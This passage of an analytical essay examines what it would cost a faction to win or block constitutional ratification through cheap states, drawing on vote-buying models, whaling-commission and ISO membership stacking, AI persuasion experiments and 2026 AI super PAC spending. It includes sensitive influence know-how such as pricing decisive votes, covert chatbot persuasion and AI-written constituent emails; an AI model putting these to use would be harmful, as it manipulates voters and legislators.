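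Neither total accounts for an opponent. If a faction pays the eight cheapest units exactly their prices, each is only just willing to agree, so an opponent can defeat the change by paying any one of them a little to refuse.

If the opponent has 6 to spend, the faction spends least by winning nine units, one more than it needs. With eight, the opponent has to win back only one, so the faction must pay each unit 6 more than its price, for a total of 84. With nine, the opponent has to win back two, so 3 extra per unit is enough and the total is 72. With ten, the opponent has to win back three, so 2 extra per unit is enough, but the faction must also pay the most expensive unit, and the total is 75.

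The next table shows the cost of each coalition for different opposing budgets.

| Opponent's budget | Cost of winning 8 units | Cost of winning 9 | Cost of winning 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 45 | 55 |
| 2 | 52 | 54 | 62 |
| 6 | 84 | 72 | 75 |
| 12 | 132 | 99 | 95 |

The example follows the model in *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996). Two buyers make offers in turn, and the losing side always gets a last chance to break up the winner's coalition. *Buying Supermajorities* showed that buying a coalition larger than the minimum can cost less than buying a minimal one, and concluded that minimal coalitions should be rare. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks, 2000) corrected the earlier paper's condition for when minimal coalitions form. In the table, eight units are the cheapest choice only when the opponent has little to spend.

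In the example, the faction pays each unit in its coalition that unit's price plus the same extra amount. Uneven extra payments would waste money, because the opponent would ignore the units that received the most extra and target the others.

A faction that wants to block the change has the same problem. If its opponent has 6 to spend, protecting three refusals costs 24, protecting four costs 22 and protecting five costs 25. The cheapest way to block therefore costs 22, a little under a third of the 72 needed to ratify. Without opposition, blocking costs a sixth as much as ratifying. Opposition raises both costs, but in this example it raises the cost of blocking by a larger multiple.

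*Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) was the first laboratory test of the model, more than 20 years later. Participants played rival lobbies bidding for the votes of seven legislators with preprogrammed responses. They bought supermajorities, as the model predicts, and mostly changed the size of their coalitions in the predicted direction when the opponent's budget or the legislators' preferences changed. The model was much less accurate about exactly how many legislators they would pay, and how much. It also predicted less well when both lobbies made their offers at the same time.

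### How large an advantage a faction needs

The theory can also show how much richer than its opponent a faction must be. *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty* (Le Breton and Zaporozhets, 2008) studies the *hurdle factor*, a term from the economists Daniel Diermeier and Roger Myerson. The hurdle factor is how many times its opponent's budget a lobby needs to be sure of winning if it makes its offers first. The simplest version of the model assumes that voters have no preference of their own and take the better offer.

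To find the hurdle factor for ratification, suppose a faction that supports the amendment offers each of the 50 states the same amount. Its opponent needs 13 states to block, so 13 of these payments must add up to at least the opponent's budget. Each payment is then one-thirteenth of that budget, and all 50 cost 50/13, or about 3.8, times the budget. If the blocking side makes its offers first, its opponent needs 38 states, and the factor is 50/38, or about 1.3. Neither figure depends on population, because every state counts equally.

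The factor for ratification rises quickly if some states will refuse any offer. With ten such states, the opponent needs only three of the other 40, so the faction needs 40/3, or about 13, times the opponent's budget. With 12 such states, the opponent needs just one of the remaining 38, so the faction must match the opponent's entire budget in each of them, which takes 38 times as much money. A thirteenth such state makes ratification impossible. States that are certain to ratify lower the factor more slowly. If there are 24 of them and no state is certain to refuse, the faction has to protect the other 26, and the factor falls from 3.8 to 2.

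The cost of winning a vote depends on the voting rule. In the United Nations Security Council, a resolution needs nine of 15 votes and the consent of all five permanent members. Any permanent member can block it alone, while it takes seven of the ten other members to do so. Le Breton and Zaporozhets calculate that a lobby seeking to pass a resolution would have to pay each permanent member as much as the opposing lobby's whole budget and each other member a seventh of that, for a total of about 6.4 times the opposing lobby's budget. No state has a veto over ordinary amendments, so a faction can replace an expensive state with a cheaper one as long as firm opponents leave it other states to choose from.

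#### Two chambers and two stages

When several chambers must all approve a change, their hurdle factors add up, because the opponent can spend its whole budget on whichever chamber is weakest. Just over a third of either house of Congress can stop a proposal, so each house has a factor of about 3 and Congress has a factor of about 6. If the same opponent can save its money for the states, the combined factor for Congress and the states is nearly 10.

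This treats each state as a single voter. If the faction must win over individual legislators, each chamber that decides by majority has a factor of about 2, so a two-chamber state has a factor of about 4. Securing all 50 states against an opponent who needs 13 then takes roughly 15 times the opponent's budget. A blocking faction that moves first can concentrate on one chamber in each state, so it needs about 2.5 times its opponent's budget. Le Breton and Zaporozhets find a similar pattern in ordinary federal lawmaking, where a lobby that moves first to stop a bill would pay the president and senators but no members of the House.

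The figure of 15 assumes that every second chamber decides independently. *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism* (Brown and Garlick, 2023) finds that this is most likely in professionalised legislatures, whose members have the time and resources to examine bills from the other chamber. In those states, the second chamber passes a smaller share of the first chamber's bills. Where the second chamber usually goes along with the first, a faction may have to fight for only one chamber. Many small states, including Wyoming, Montana and the Dakotas, have part-time legislatures, so they may be easier to win for a reason largely unrelated to their number of voters.

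Legislators can also raise the price themselves. In *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, Diermeier and Myerson (1999) show that when a bill must also pass another chamber or survive a presidential veto, a chamber has an incentive to adopt supermajority rules or give some of its own members a veto, because in their model this increases what lobbies must pay its members. The Kansas legislature's two-thirds rule for ratification also raises the price in the model, since it lets 14 of the 40 senators block and so raises the Senate's factor from 2 to about 2.9. This isn't evidence that Kansas adopted the rule for that reason.

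### Who gets the last offer

The hurdle factors depend heavily on who makes the last offer. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, whom Fehrler and Schneider quote, see no reason why one interest group should be able to act before another. Groseclose and Snyder justify a fixed order by arguing that supporters of a change have to build a coalition, while defenders of the status quo can wait and attack it.

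Article V only partly fits this defence. A state that refuses to ratify an amendment can still ratify it later, but a state that ratifies may not be able to rescind. If it can't, opponents cannot win back the states they lose. They have to keep at least 13 states from ratifying, while supporters can try again every year in whichever of those is easiest to win. The order of offers alone changes the budget supporters need fivefold. They need slightly more than 38/50, or 76%, of the opponents' budget if they make the last offer, and 3.8 times the opponents' budget if the opponents make it.

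A blocking faction should also aim for more than 13 states, because with exactly 13 refusals, the amendment passes if just one of them later ratifies. Fifteen states had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment when its deadline expired, so its opponents could have lost two of those states and still blocked it.

Le Breton and Zaporozhets describe another model, by Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, in which the two sides keep responding to each other's offers and neither has the advantage of a final one. When budgets are limited, each side's strength is its budget plus half the total value that legislators place on voting its way, and the stronger side wins. The result applies only to simple majorities, so it gives no figure for Article V. But it suggests that in a long campaign, money and support among legislators can each make up for a lack of the other.

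### Paying only for decisive votes

The price can fall almost to zero if a faction can make its offer to each voter depend on how the others vote. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes three neighbours who own a green space that a developer wants to build on. All three would be worse off if they sold, and two votes are enough to approve the sale. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, and full compensation for losing the green space if that neighbour's vote decides the outcome.

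If the other two both vote yes or both vote no, a neighbour's vote changes nothing, so voting yes earns a penny. If the other two split, the neighbour's vote is decisive, and the developer covers the neighbour's loss. Voting yes is therefore better in every case. All three vote yes, and because no single vote is then decisive, the developer pays only three pennies for the land.

The trick works for a committee of any size and under any voting rule except unanimity. In the published version, Dal Bó (2007) says the key condition is that the buyer can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

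In theory, a faction could use this method to block an amendment. It would promise each state a small benefit for refusing to ratify, and a large one if exactly 13 states had refused by the deadline. If 14 or more refused, no single refusal would be decisive, and the faction would owe only the small benefits. The method works less well for ratification because states ratify one at a time and the amendment takes effect with the thirty-eighth. At that point all 38 ratifications are decisive, so the faction owes each of those states the large benefit. It could avoid this only if the contract also counted later ratifications, which the remaining states would have little reason to provide.

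Several of Dal Bó's assumptions also fail for state legislatures. The basic model has a single buyer. If a rival can make offers too, capture is no longer costless unless entering the contest costs something and the rival stays out. The model's voters care only about the result, whereas legislators also answer to constituents for how they voted and belong to parties that can coordinate their members to refuse an offer. A promise of a large reward for a decisive vote would also be hard to disguise as an ordinary campaign donation. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why legislators may give away votes they think will not matter than for estimating what a state would cost.

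The order in which a buyer approaches voters matters for a similar reason. In a model by Chen (2019), a leader makes up-front payments to committee members one after another. The leader needs the first members to win and has to compensate them fully, but can win without the later ones and pays them almost nothing. This suggests that the average price of a state could be misleading for an amendment, because the early ratifications may account for most of the cost. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) add uncertainty about what committee members want, which affects how likely each member thinks their vote is to be decisive. A legislator who does not know how the other 49 states will act faces that kind of uncertainty.

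*On the buyability of voting bodies* (Morgan and Várdy, 2011) finds that a larger voting body is harder to buy when there is only one buyer, but can be easier to buy when interest groups compete. The paper also finds that a secret ballot works well against competing buyers but much less well against a single one. Legislators vote on ratification in public, so a faction can check whether the legislators it paid voted as agreed.

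### Whether small states are cheap

The best-known evidence that small states cost less to win comes from the US Senate. The political scientist Frances Lee argued that senators who need votes for a spending bill have reason to seek them from small states. An amount that would transform Wyoming's budget would hardly matter to California's, but the two states' senators have equal votes. In *Senate Democracy* (2019), the law professor Orts lists removing the "unfair bargaining advantages of small states" among the benefits of giving large states more senators.

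The economist Brian Knight tested the idea by comparing local projects in House and Senate spending bills. Small states got more money per resident in the Senate's bills, where they have as many votes as large states, than in the House's, where they have fewer. Comparing the two chambers helps rule out the explanation that small states just need more federal money. Knight found support for two other explanations. Small states' votes cost less to win, and small states have more senators per resident on the committees that write the bills, who can direct money home without selling their votes.

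A high payment per resident can still be a small total payment, so this evidence is consistent with a total that rises with population, but less than proportionally. The evidence also concerns money, which senators can divide and trade. State legislators have much less to trade when an amendment is about abortion or guns, and a grant that wins a senator's vote for a highway bill may not change anyone's mind on those issues.

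Campaign costs vary with the size of the district as well as the size of the state. The New Hampshire House has about 3,500 people per seat, so candidates can campaign largely on foot, and many spend very little. A Texas Senate district has about a million people, and candidates there usually have to pay for advertising. A seat in a competitive California district can cost several million dollars.

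A low cost per seat can be misleading, because New Hampshire's House has 400 seats. A faction that spent the same amount per voter everywhere would pay far less for one New Hampshire seat than for one Texas seat, but a majority in either state's House would cost about the same per resident. Small districts save money only if campaigning in them costs less per voter, for example because volunteers can replace television advertising.

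Spending also tends to be higher in competitive races. In a safe district, money may not change the result, however few people live there. The cheapest state to win may be a large one where a chamber is nearly tied and a few hundred votes could change control, while no realistic amount of spending may be enough to win a small state with a secure majority.

Dal Bó cites data collected by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder on certain American interest groups, which received political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they had spent. One explanation is that interest groups can capture politicians at almost no cost. Another is that the benefits had other causes and the spending bought very little, in which case the ratio can't be used to estimate the price of a vote.

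### An amendment without an opponent

The campaign for the Twenty-Seventh Amendment shows how little ratification can cost when nobody tries to stop it. In 1982 Gregory Watson, a 20-year-old student at the University of Texas, wrote a term paper arguing that the states could still ratify the congressional pay amendment of 1789. According to Paulsen's *A General Theory of Article V*, the term paper got a C, and Watson then began writing to state legislators on an electric typewriter. Of the 38 ratifications that completed the amendment, 30 came between 1983 and May 1992. At the 1992 stamp price of 29 cents, mailing a letter to each of the roughly 7,400 state legislators would have cost about $2,100.

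Watson also avoided the most expensive stage, which is winning two-thirds of both houses of Congress. Congress had already proposed the amendment and set no deadline for ratifying it.

The lack of opposition matters because the hurdle factor of 3.8 multiplies the opponent's budget, so the result is zero when opponents spend nothing. Supporters then have to overcome only the state legislators' own reluctance, and most legislators had little reason to resist limits on congressional pay rises. Members of Congress had the strongest reason to organise against the amendment because it affected their own pay, but its ratification surprised them. They then voted to accept it by 99 to 0 in the Senate and 414 to 3 in the House.

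Paulsen thinks legislators may have meant many of the 1980s ratifications mostly as symbolic gestures. If so, they behaved like Dal Bó's neighbours and gave away votes they did not expect to be decisive. Watson's letters were only part of the cause. Paulsen also points to public anger over congressional pay, including a late-night Senate pay rise in 1991, and over a scandal about members' bounced cheques. Five states ratified in May 1992 alone. A faction could not count on winning another amendment this cheaply, especially once its opponents had noticed.

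### Bodies that give every country one vote

International organisations that give every member one vote are a closer test of whether a faction can win a supermajority through the members that are easiest to win over. Unlike new American states, countries can also join at short notice.

#### The International Whaling Commission

The International Whaling Commission adopted a ban on commercial whaling in 1982 and can end it only if three-fourths of the members voting yes or no agree. Japan, which wanted to resume commercial whaling, gave fisheries aid to small countries in the Caribbean, the Pacific and West Africa, many of which joined the commission and voted with Japan. In 2001 Masayuki Komatsu, a senior Japanese fisheries official, described development aid as one of Japan's tools for winning support. Japan's government denied that it was buying votes.

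In 2006, at a meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, this coalition passed a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary, by 33 votes to 32. Those in favour included Tuvalu and Nauru, with about 10,000 people each, and Mongolia and Mali, which have no coast. But the declaration did not lift the ban. That would have taken 49 of the 65 votes cast for or against, 16 more than Japan's side had.

The aid and the votes may also have had a common cause. Small fishing nations have reasons to resist international limits on what they can catch, and Japan had reasons unrelated to whales to give them aid, including access to their tuna. The coalition of 33 also included countries such as Norway and Iceland, which hunt whales themselves and did not need to be paid for their votes.

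Japan's opponents also recruited new members. After the 2006 vote, Britain urged more anti-whaling countries to join, and by the next year Japan's side had lost its majority. In 2018 the commission voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling, and Japan left the following year. Japan's long effort had produced a bare majority once but never a three-fourths majority.

The ban itself is a stronger example of small countries helping to form a supermajority. In 1982, 25 members voted for it, seven voted against and five abstained. With seven votes against, the ban needed 21 in favour, so it would have failed if five supporters had stayed away. Membership had more than doubled in the previous few years, and many of the new members, including Antigua, St Lucia and the Seychelles, voted for the ban. A former Greenpeace consultant later said that campaigners had recruited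 small countries and paid their membership fees.

The result therefore depended on new members, but it is much less clear that it depended on buying them. Others that joined in those years, such as India, West Germany and Switzerland, were neither small nor cheap to buy. The ban also had broad public support in many countries, which probably made the votes easier to win.

#### The vote on Office Open XML

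In 2007 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner body for electrical standards considered Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML. Approval required at least two-thirds of the votes cast by "participating" members of the relevant committee to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all national votes to be against. Abstentions did not count.

Eleven countries, including Cyprus, Malta, Jamaica, Lebanon and Côte d'Ivoire, became participating members shortly before the ballot closed in September. Nine of them voted yes, Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. Of the 22 longer-standing members that voted yes or no, only eight voted yes. The newcomers raised the approval rate from 36% to 53%, still well short of two-thirds. The format also failed the other requirement.

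The timing suggests that someone encouraged the new members to join, but does not show that anyone paid them. Microsoft and its partners lobbied for the format, while rivals including IBM lobbied against it, and the dispute could have attracted countries with a genuine interest in the outcome. There is clearer evidence of pressure in Sweden, where more than 20 companies, most of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just before it voted. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, and called the offer a mistake. The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote, saying that one company had voted twice.

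In the second ballot, in March 2008, 24 of 32 participating members voted yes, exactly three-fourths, and the format became a standard. This time it would have passed without the newcomers, since 16 of the 22 longer-standing members that took a side, or 73%, voted yes. It passed because established members changed their votes. Seven of those 16, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, had voted no in 2007. Changes to the text between the ballots or further lobbying may have persuaded them.

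## Whether an advantage in AI becomes influence over state legislatures

A faction with an advantage in AI could have more persuasive messages, more campaign and lobbying labour, better planning, and more money from AI than its rivals. Any of these would lower the cost of winning over a state legislature only if it changed what voters or legislators do. Experiments show that a short conversation with a chatbot can change people's political opinions. But getting voters into such a conversation is much harder, and most of the money AI groups spent on competitive congressional races in 2026 went to candidates who lost in November.

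### Persuading people who agree to talk

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points and a later version by 11.8.

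The experiments also tested what makes a model persuasive, which affects how far ahead of its rivals a faction could get. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the earlier version of GPT-4o. A rival without access to the best models could therefore get much of the same persuasive power from a free one. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

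*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied real elections. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the effects were about ten points. When the chatbots had to argue without facts or evidence, the effects fell by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland.

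The same researchers also ran an experiment with about 500 people on Massachusetts Question 4, a 2024 ballot measure to legalise certain psychedelic drugs. A chatbot that argued for the measure raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points, compared with a conversation on another subject. A chatbot that argued against it lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points. Among everyone else, those who talked to the "yes" chatbot ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to the "no" chatbot.

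These effects are large, but the experiment was small. Only 99 strong opponents took part, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect on them runs from 6 to 24 points. People probably had firmer opinions about Trump and Harris than about psychedelics, which may explain why opinions on the ballot measure shifted more. An obscure constitutional amendment might resemble Question 4 at first, but a long national campaign would make it familiar. Voters would not decide on the amendment themselves, so a change in their opinions would matter only if it influenced their legislators.

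#### Compared with advertisements and human persuaders

Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the shifts in the US presidential experiment were larger than the average effect of political advertising. A direct comparison is less favourable to AI. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had some people talk to a chatbot and others watch a video. In one experiment, with 5,198 people, the chatbot changed views on immigration about as much as a three-minute video of a teacher. In another, with 5,267 people and three issues, it did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

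Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for eight hours on average and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. When the researchers limited AI to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver in a few minutes.

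*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, that measured how many people signed a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the increase came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition. A faction could similarly use AI to get its existing supporters to write to their legislators, without changing anyone's mind.

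#### How long the effects last

Four of these projects contacted participants again later.

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect on opinion that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (UK issues) | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues (US election) | One month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues (immigration) | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (UK issues) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

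In the longest follow-up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Opponents of an amendment usually have to keep 13 states from ratifying for seven years, so one round of conversations would not be enough. Nobody yet knows whether repeating the conversations would keep opinions changed or people would stop responding.

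### Reaching people who are not listening

Almost all these experiments paid people to discuss politics, but a campaign has to find voters who will do so without pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much difference this makes. They built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, one of the 13 smallest states. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

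Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Covert persuasion had little effect partly because the chatbot did so little of it. The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose basic income as the subject, which comes up in talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the group never saw a mention. The mentions were also brief, and people whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings to mention basic income were no more persuaded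 than the rest.

A company that controls a popular chatbot could try harder to influence users, for example by training the model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions. But even with the milder approach, users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Basic income was also an easy issue on which to change people's minds, because few have firm views on it. Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to have even less effect on a more polarised issue.

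Campaigns can instead start the conversation themselves. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a Democratic-aligned group hired Convos, which builds chatbots for candidates, to text more than a million voters. The texts led to just over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, according to Deseret News (2026), or about one for every hundred voters texted.

If a faction texted every voter in the 13 smallest states, about 5.8 million people at 2022 turnout, and 1% replied, it would have 58,000 conversations. Even if each had as large an effect as the open conversation about basic income, the faction would gain about 12,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total. This could decide a few very close legislative races, but it would not win a chamber where the other party has a secure majority.

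Chen and colleagues estimated that, including the cost of reaching people, AI costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, although traditional methods were much easier to use on a large scale. At these prices, a dollar spent on AI persuades at most about twice as many voters as a dollar spent on traditional methods. That is well short of the 3.8-fold spending advantage a faction would need to secure ratification if its opponent could make the last offer. The estimate dates from May 2025, and the models have improved since, but better models do not make voters more likely to reply.

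### When both sides use AI

If both sides have AI, much of its effect could cancel out. In the US presidential experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people who intended to vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. If each campaign had reached the same number of similar voters, Harris would have gained less than a point overall. But each participant heard only one side, so the experiment does not show what happens when a voter hears both.

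The outcome of a contest depends on how much more persuasive one side is than the other. Suppose a faction uses AI, its rival uses professional canvassers, and each holds the same number of text conversations. On the 2026 estimates, the faction's advantage is 5.9 points, less than half of AI's full effect. If the rival also uses AI, but with a model trained on a tenth as much computing power, the advantage is about 1.6 points on the 2025 estimate. A faction would gain more by holding many more conversations than its rival, but only if enough voters replied.

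The companies that build the models could have another advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies can decide which positions their models will argue for, so they could favour one side even if both had equal access. Freely available models limit this power, because a rival can train one to produce arguments that a commercial model won't produce.

### Labour and planning

Campaigns already use AI to do work that once needed staff. More than half of campaign consultants say they use it regularly, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that some companies train bots to text in a candidate's voice. The bots can talk with thousands of voters at once and record what each wants from a representative. A campaign could use those records long after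 the conversations stop affecting voters' opinions.

AI can also write to legislators. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails on policy issues to more than 7,000 state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators were only slightly less likely to answer the AI-written ones. This suggests that a faction could imitate a large number of concerned constituents, but a reply doesn't show that a legislator would change a vote. If legislators come to expect AI-written emails, they may pay less attention to all written messages and more to people who visit in person.

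There is less evidence that AI improves a campaign's planning. In one small example from the petition experiments, a model that could choose freely among persuasive tactics raised signing by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for the best single tactic. Choosing which races to enter could matter more than choosing what to say. Groups that spend on elections often choose races badly, or at least unluckily, as the cryptocurrency industry did in 2026.

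Fairshake, the industry's main super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates), spent $154.5 million. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, by the newsletter writer Molly White (2026), about half of that money backed candidates who lost. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. With AI that predicted results better, Fairshake might have avoided some of the races it lost. But a faction that needs a particular state has fewer races to choose from, and the ones that matter most may be the hardest to predict.

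### What AI groups spent in 2025 and 2026

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network opposes separate AI regulation in each state and wants a single national policy. Its main rival, Public First, favours stronger regulation and received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic.

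Meta set up its own committees for state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California. By February 2026 it had committed about $65 million to them, and it began with races in Texas and Illinois. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, August 2026) reported that super PACs on both sides of the debate over AI regulation were spending on the midterms.

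The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had written an AI regulation bill. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by the news site the Intercept, which found that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on all the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. He lost in June. Both sides spent heavily and other issues mattered too, so the result does not show how many votes the spending changed. Other state legislators may still have concluded that an AI bill could bring expensive opposition.

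AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into competitive general election races by late October. By then, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. The table below shows the AI money in competitive races for Congress, using the results in White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. It leaves out cryptocurrency money, which was far larger, and races that were still undecided on November 4.

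| Race | AI money | Result for the side it backed |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $612,000 against Buckhout | Won |
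| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $1.6 million for Manny Rutinel or against Gabe Evans | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts | Won |

In these races, about $7.6 million went to the losing side and $2.5 million to the winning side. These totals slightly understate the AI groups' success, because Marques and Buckhout won the primaries in which AI groups had supported them. The industry was also divided. Public First supported Marques, who lost, and Ricketts, who won, and it opposed Evans, who lost his seat. The money against Buckhout came from the Guardrails Alliance, another group that wants stronger regulation.

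#### Few of the targets were small states

Two of the states in the table, Maine and Nebraska, are among the 13 smallest. Montana, another of the 13, also had a race still undecided on November 4 that AI or cryptocurrency groups had entered. All three contests were for Congress, so they provide little evidence of what it would cost to influence a state legislature.

A small state can still attract a lot of money. In Nebraska, Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent who was challenging Ricketts. That was nearly $7 per resident, compared with about $5 per resident in Ohio, where the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million and lost.

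AI groups had good reason to concentrate on large states, since they wanted to influence AI regulation and a law in California, New York, Texas or Illinois affects far more customers than one in Wyoming. A faction seeking a constitutional amendment would choose differently, because each state counts equally. The lack of AI money in small states in 2026 therefore doesn't show that their legislatures would be hard to win.

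### Right-to-compute laws

The AI industry's allies have already won a law in a small state without large election spending. Montana adopted the Right to Compute Act in April 2025, months before Leading the Future began. The Act lets the state restrict the lawful private use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict fundamental rights. The Act also requires a risk management policy for AI-controlled critical infrastructure.

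Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, sponsored the bill, and the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana, promoted it. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together conservative state legislators and businesses, then adopted a model version for other states. In New Hampshire, the Republican representative Keith Ammon proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution. This is harder than passing a statute because an amendment needs the support of three-fifths of each chamber and two-thirds of the voters. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so any new attempt there would need their support.

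Model bills may be especially useful where legislators have little time and few staff. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that legislators with less of both relied more on ALEC's bills. Montana's legislature normally meets for only 90 days every two years, and New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year. A faction with plenty of AI labour could offer such legislators research, draft bills and answers to objections, although legislators can now get much of this from AI themselves.

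Montana's law is weak evidence that a faction could win a ratification vote there. Many Montana legislators already favoured property rights and limited government, and the bill gave them a new way to act on those views. The bill also attracted little national attention, whereas a constitutional amendment would attract a great deal. Some legislators who welcomed the bill might oppose the amendment on the same principles.

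### Public opinion and signs of a backlash

The AI industry is unpopular with many of the voters it would need. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a May 2026 Siena University and New York Times poll, 16% of registered voters said AI was mostly good and 35% said mostly bad, according to FiftyPlusOne.

Dislike of AI does not necessarily make people resist its arguments. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that identified itself as AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Suspicion of political bias seems to matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people perceived it as biased. Voters who knew that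 a faction had paid for a chatbot might distrust it for the same reason.

The super PACs seem to have worried about a backlash. Sledge (2026) reported in the Intercept article *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they were changing tactics because voters in both parties had turned against AI. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group said this broke disclosure rules. One possible motive was to hide a connection to AI, though companies and donors conceal political spending for many other reasons.

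After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First had an interest in that interpretation, and the results do not establish it. AI groups supported eight Republicans in the table, and seven of them lost. But Republicans lost across the country in November, including in many races without AI money. Marques lost even though the AI group supporting him favoured regulation. Showing a backlash would require comparing similar candidates with and without AI money, or testing how voters react when they learn who paid for an advertisement.

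The evidence that the money drew attention and organised opposition is better. Bores told the Intercept that the spending in the New York race "really served to elevate the issue of AI", although he had just lost and had reason to say so. The Guardrails Alliance and Public First both spent against candidates they considered too friendly to the industry. Such opposition would make an amendment more expensive for a faction with an advantage in AI. Gregory Watson could get the Twenty-Seventh Amendment ratified cheaply because almost nobody was trying to stop it, but a faction known for its AI would probably face well-funded opponents from the start.

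## Whether an AI-advantaged faction could ratify or block through the cheapest states

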